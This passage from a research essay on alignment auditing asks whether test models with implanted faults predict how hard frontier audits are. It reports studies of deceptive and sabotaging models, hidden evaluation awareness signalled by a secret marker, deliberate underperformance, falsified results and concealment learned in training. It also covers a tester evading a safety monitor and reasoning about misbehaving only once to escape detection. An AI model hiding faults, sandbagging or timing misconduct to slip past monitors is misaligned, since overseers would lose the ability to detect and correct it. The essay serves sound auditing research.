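The premise about broad training rests largely on Minder and colleagues' finding that ordinary chat training left few or no traces in activation differences. Their method reveals the subject of the training, and chat training has no single subject, so the result follows partly from the method. It therefore doesn't show that a particular fault learned during broad training would leave no trace. The experiments that mixed implants with unrelated web text are closer to that case, and the traces did fade in them. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults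 emerge more diffusely.

The Claude Sonnet 4 exercise is the best evidence on the other side. Its four models became misaligned through something close to Anthropic's normal training, and the automated audit still rated each of them below its baseline. A short manual review then found deception in all four that was serious enough to have triggered a major investigation. The reviewers also found concerning behaviour in the baselines, though less of it, so the contrast was imperfect. Even so, these faults were still detectable after broader training.

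Without a clean original model, auditors can't use model diffing, and introspection adapters are much less effective. However, the tools that performed best in AuditBench don't use the original model.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who relied on spontaneous remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

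Models have not improved steadily on Anthropic's tests of secrecy. In one test, the model's instructions contain a password it must never reveal, and an investigator tries to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model kept the password reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, while Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, did about as badly as the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was somewhat better than earlier models at completing a secret task while doing something else, but it still seldom did so undetected. Anthropic warns that a secret may be harder to keep when it appears in the instructions, and that a model could deliberately underperform on such tests, though the company considers this unlikely.

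Whether a model notices a test matters only if noticing changes its behaviour, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which awareness of a test changed safety-related behaviour, and others in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the model's answers. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signs of recognising tests, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little.

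Auditors would like to detect this awareness even when a model doesn't mention it. To test whether they can, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They told the model that it belonged to this family, and further training stopped it from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The researchers then labelled each answer by whether it contained the sign, and tried to predict that label from earlier activations, using tools built on the original model.

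None of the tools was reliable. Across four sets of questions, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 and the best Activation Oracle reading 0.63. A method that translates activations into words reached 0.72. All three scores are closer to 0.5, which is chance, than to 1, which is perfect ranking. The model used the sign on nearly every question from a standard multiple-choice exam but on almost none of the tasks that test whether an agent will misbehave, so it had learned to recognise exams more than realistic audits. Unspoken awareness can already be hard to detect in a 27B model, but the study can't show whether the difficulty grows with size.

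### Why real faults may be easier to find

Test models may instead overstate the difficulty of frontier audits. Researchers deliberately train some of them to resist questioning, whereas a model with a real fault may have had no such training. If so, scores on the hardest AuditBench models understate how often auditors would find an ordinary fault.

Whether a model learns to hide a real fault probably depends on how often the fault appears. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects a model in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. A model that works against its developer in everything it does would have misbehaved often in training, where the developer would have penalised the obvious cases, so whatever misconduct survived would tend to be careful. A model that falsifies results only when someone asks it to tidy up a failed experiment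 might never have done so in training. It would then have had no reason to learn to hide the falsification, but an auditor might never make the request that triggers it.

A test model that has been through KTO and misbehaves only with a particular kind of user is difficult to audit both because it rarely shows the fault and because it has learned to deny it. Ordinary training would seldom produce this combination, since there is little opportunity to train a model to hide a fault it never shows.

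Developers can still teach concealment by accident. During Mythos Preview's training, a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward system in 8% of training episodes. Anthropic had meant to keep the two apart, because a model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave things out. The reasoning would then be a less dependable guide for auditors, though the model wouldn't necessarily lie to them.

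A developer's access is another reason to expect better results than the test scores suggest. AuditBench's investigator couldn't search the training data, whereas all three teams that found the hidden objective in Haiku could. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Once they know what the fault is, they can test successive checkpoints to see when it appeared and what the model was learning at the time. Checkpoints are less useful for discovering a fault, because so much else changes between them.

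Outsiders don't have this advantage, and AuditBench may make their position look better than it is. Its best tools count as "black-box" because they don't read activations, but they require the auditor to feed the model raw text or write the beginning of its answer, which commercial services often don't allow.

Developers can also monitor models at work inside the company, where there is no artificial test for the model to detect. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged all three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs and about 1% of normal internal use. However, a tester from the evaluation organisation METR found a strategy that almost always got past another Anthropic monitor.

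Anthropic argues that a model would find it hard to misbehave just once. Suppose it gets n good opportunities and acts on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and is then

P(exactly one) = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

The probability that the model acts exactly once is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. More often than not, the model will therefore either do nothing or act at least twice, and acting more than once gives the monitors another chance.

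Much of that probability comes from the model doing nothing, which weakens the argument. With many opportunities, the chance of no action is also about 37%. Among the cases where the model does act, it acts only once about 58% of the time. A model that could recognise one exceptionally good opportunity also wouldn't need to act at random. Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview can't reliably perform a harmless action at a specified low rate, and it was worse at this than Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

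The last reason for optimism is that auditing tools may improve along with the models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) warns that audits take so much time that researchers working unaided may not keep up with new releases. Better agents would help, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to depend less on how well their tools are packaged. Introspection adapters also drew out more correct descriptions from larger models. But the same progress makes the targets more capable, and none of these audits measures whether auditors or targets gain more.

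Some improvements don't depend on more capable models. In the saboteur game, the agent noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost track of it when combining them. Developers could address this by changing how the agent summarises its findings, which should help with both mid-size and frontier models.

### Whether training matters more than size

In both arguments, the gap between test models and frontier models is partly a matter of scale. A third view is that how a model acquired its fault affects the audit much more than scale does.

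AuditBench shows a difference of 29 percentage points between its easiest and hardest kinds of training, with size held constant, but has no corresponding figure for size. Shenoy and colleagues' work on introspection adapters offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. Going from 0.6B to 14B parameters raised the rate at which models described their behaviour by about 40 points. At 14B, the rate was about 54 points lower for the AuditBench models than for models with new behaviours of the kinds the adapter had trained on. What the models had learned, and how, therefore mattered more than a 23-fold change in size. The comparison is rough, because the AuditBench models had behaviours unfamiliar to the adapter and had also learned not to confess, and either could explain the drop.

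The work on emergent misalignment supports the same conclusion. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, model size made a difference when models were trained on either insecure code or reckless medical advice, but only one of the two clearly affected the small models.

These comparisons don't show that size is unimportant. Researchers choose recipes partly because they expect them to differ, which tends to produce large effects, but they can test only the model sizes available to them. A modest effect of size between 1B and 70B parameters could also become large in bigger models, as may happen with the spread of misalignment from training on insecure code.

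If the third view is right, a 70B model with a fault that resembles a real one is better practice for a frontier audit than a much larger model with a crude implant. Anthropic's exercises fit this view. Its auditors caught three sabotaging models built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that made no attempt to hide. They then missed another model that hadn't learned to hide either, but whose sabotage depended on circumstances they didn't think to create.
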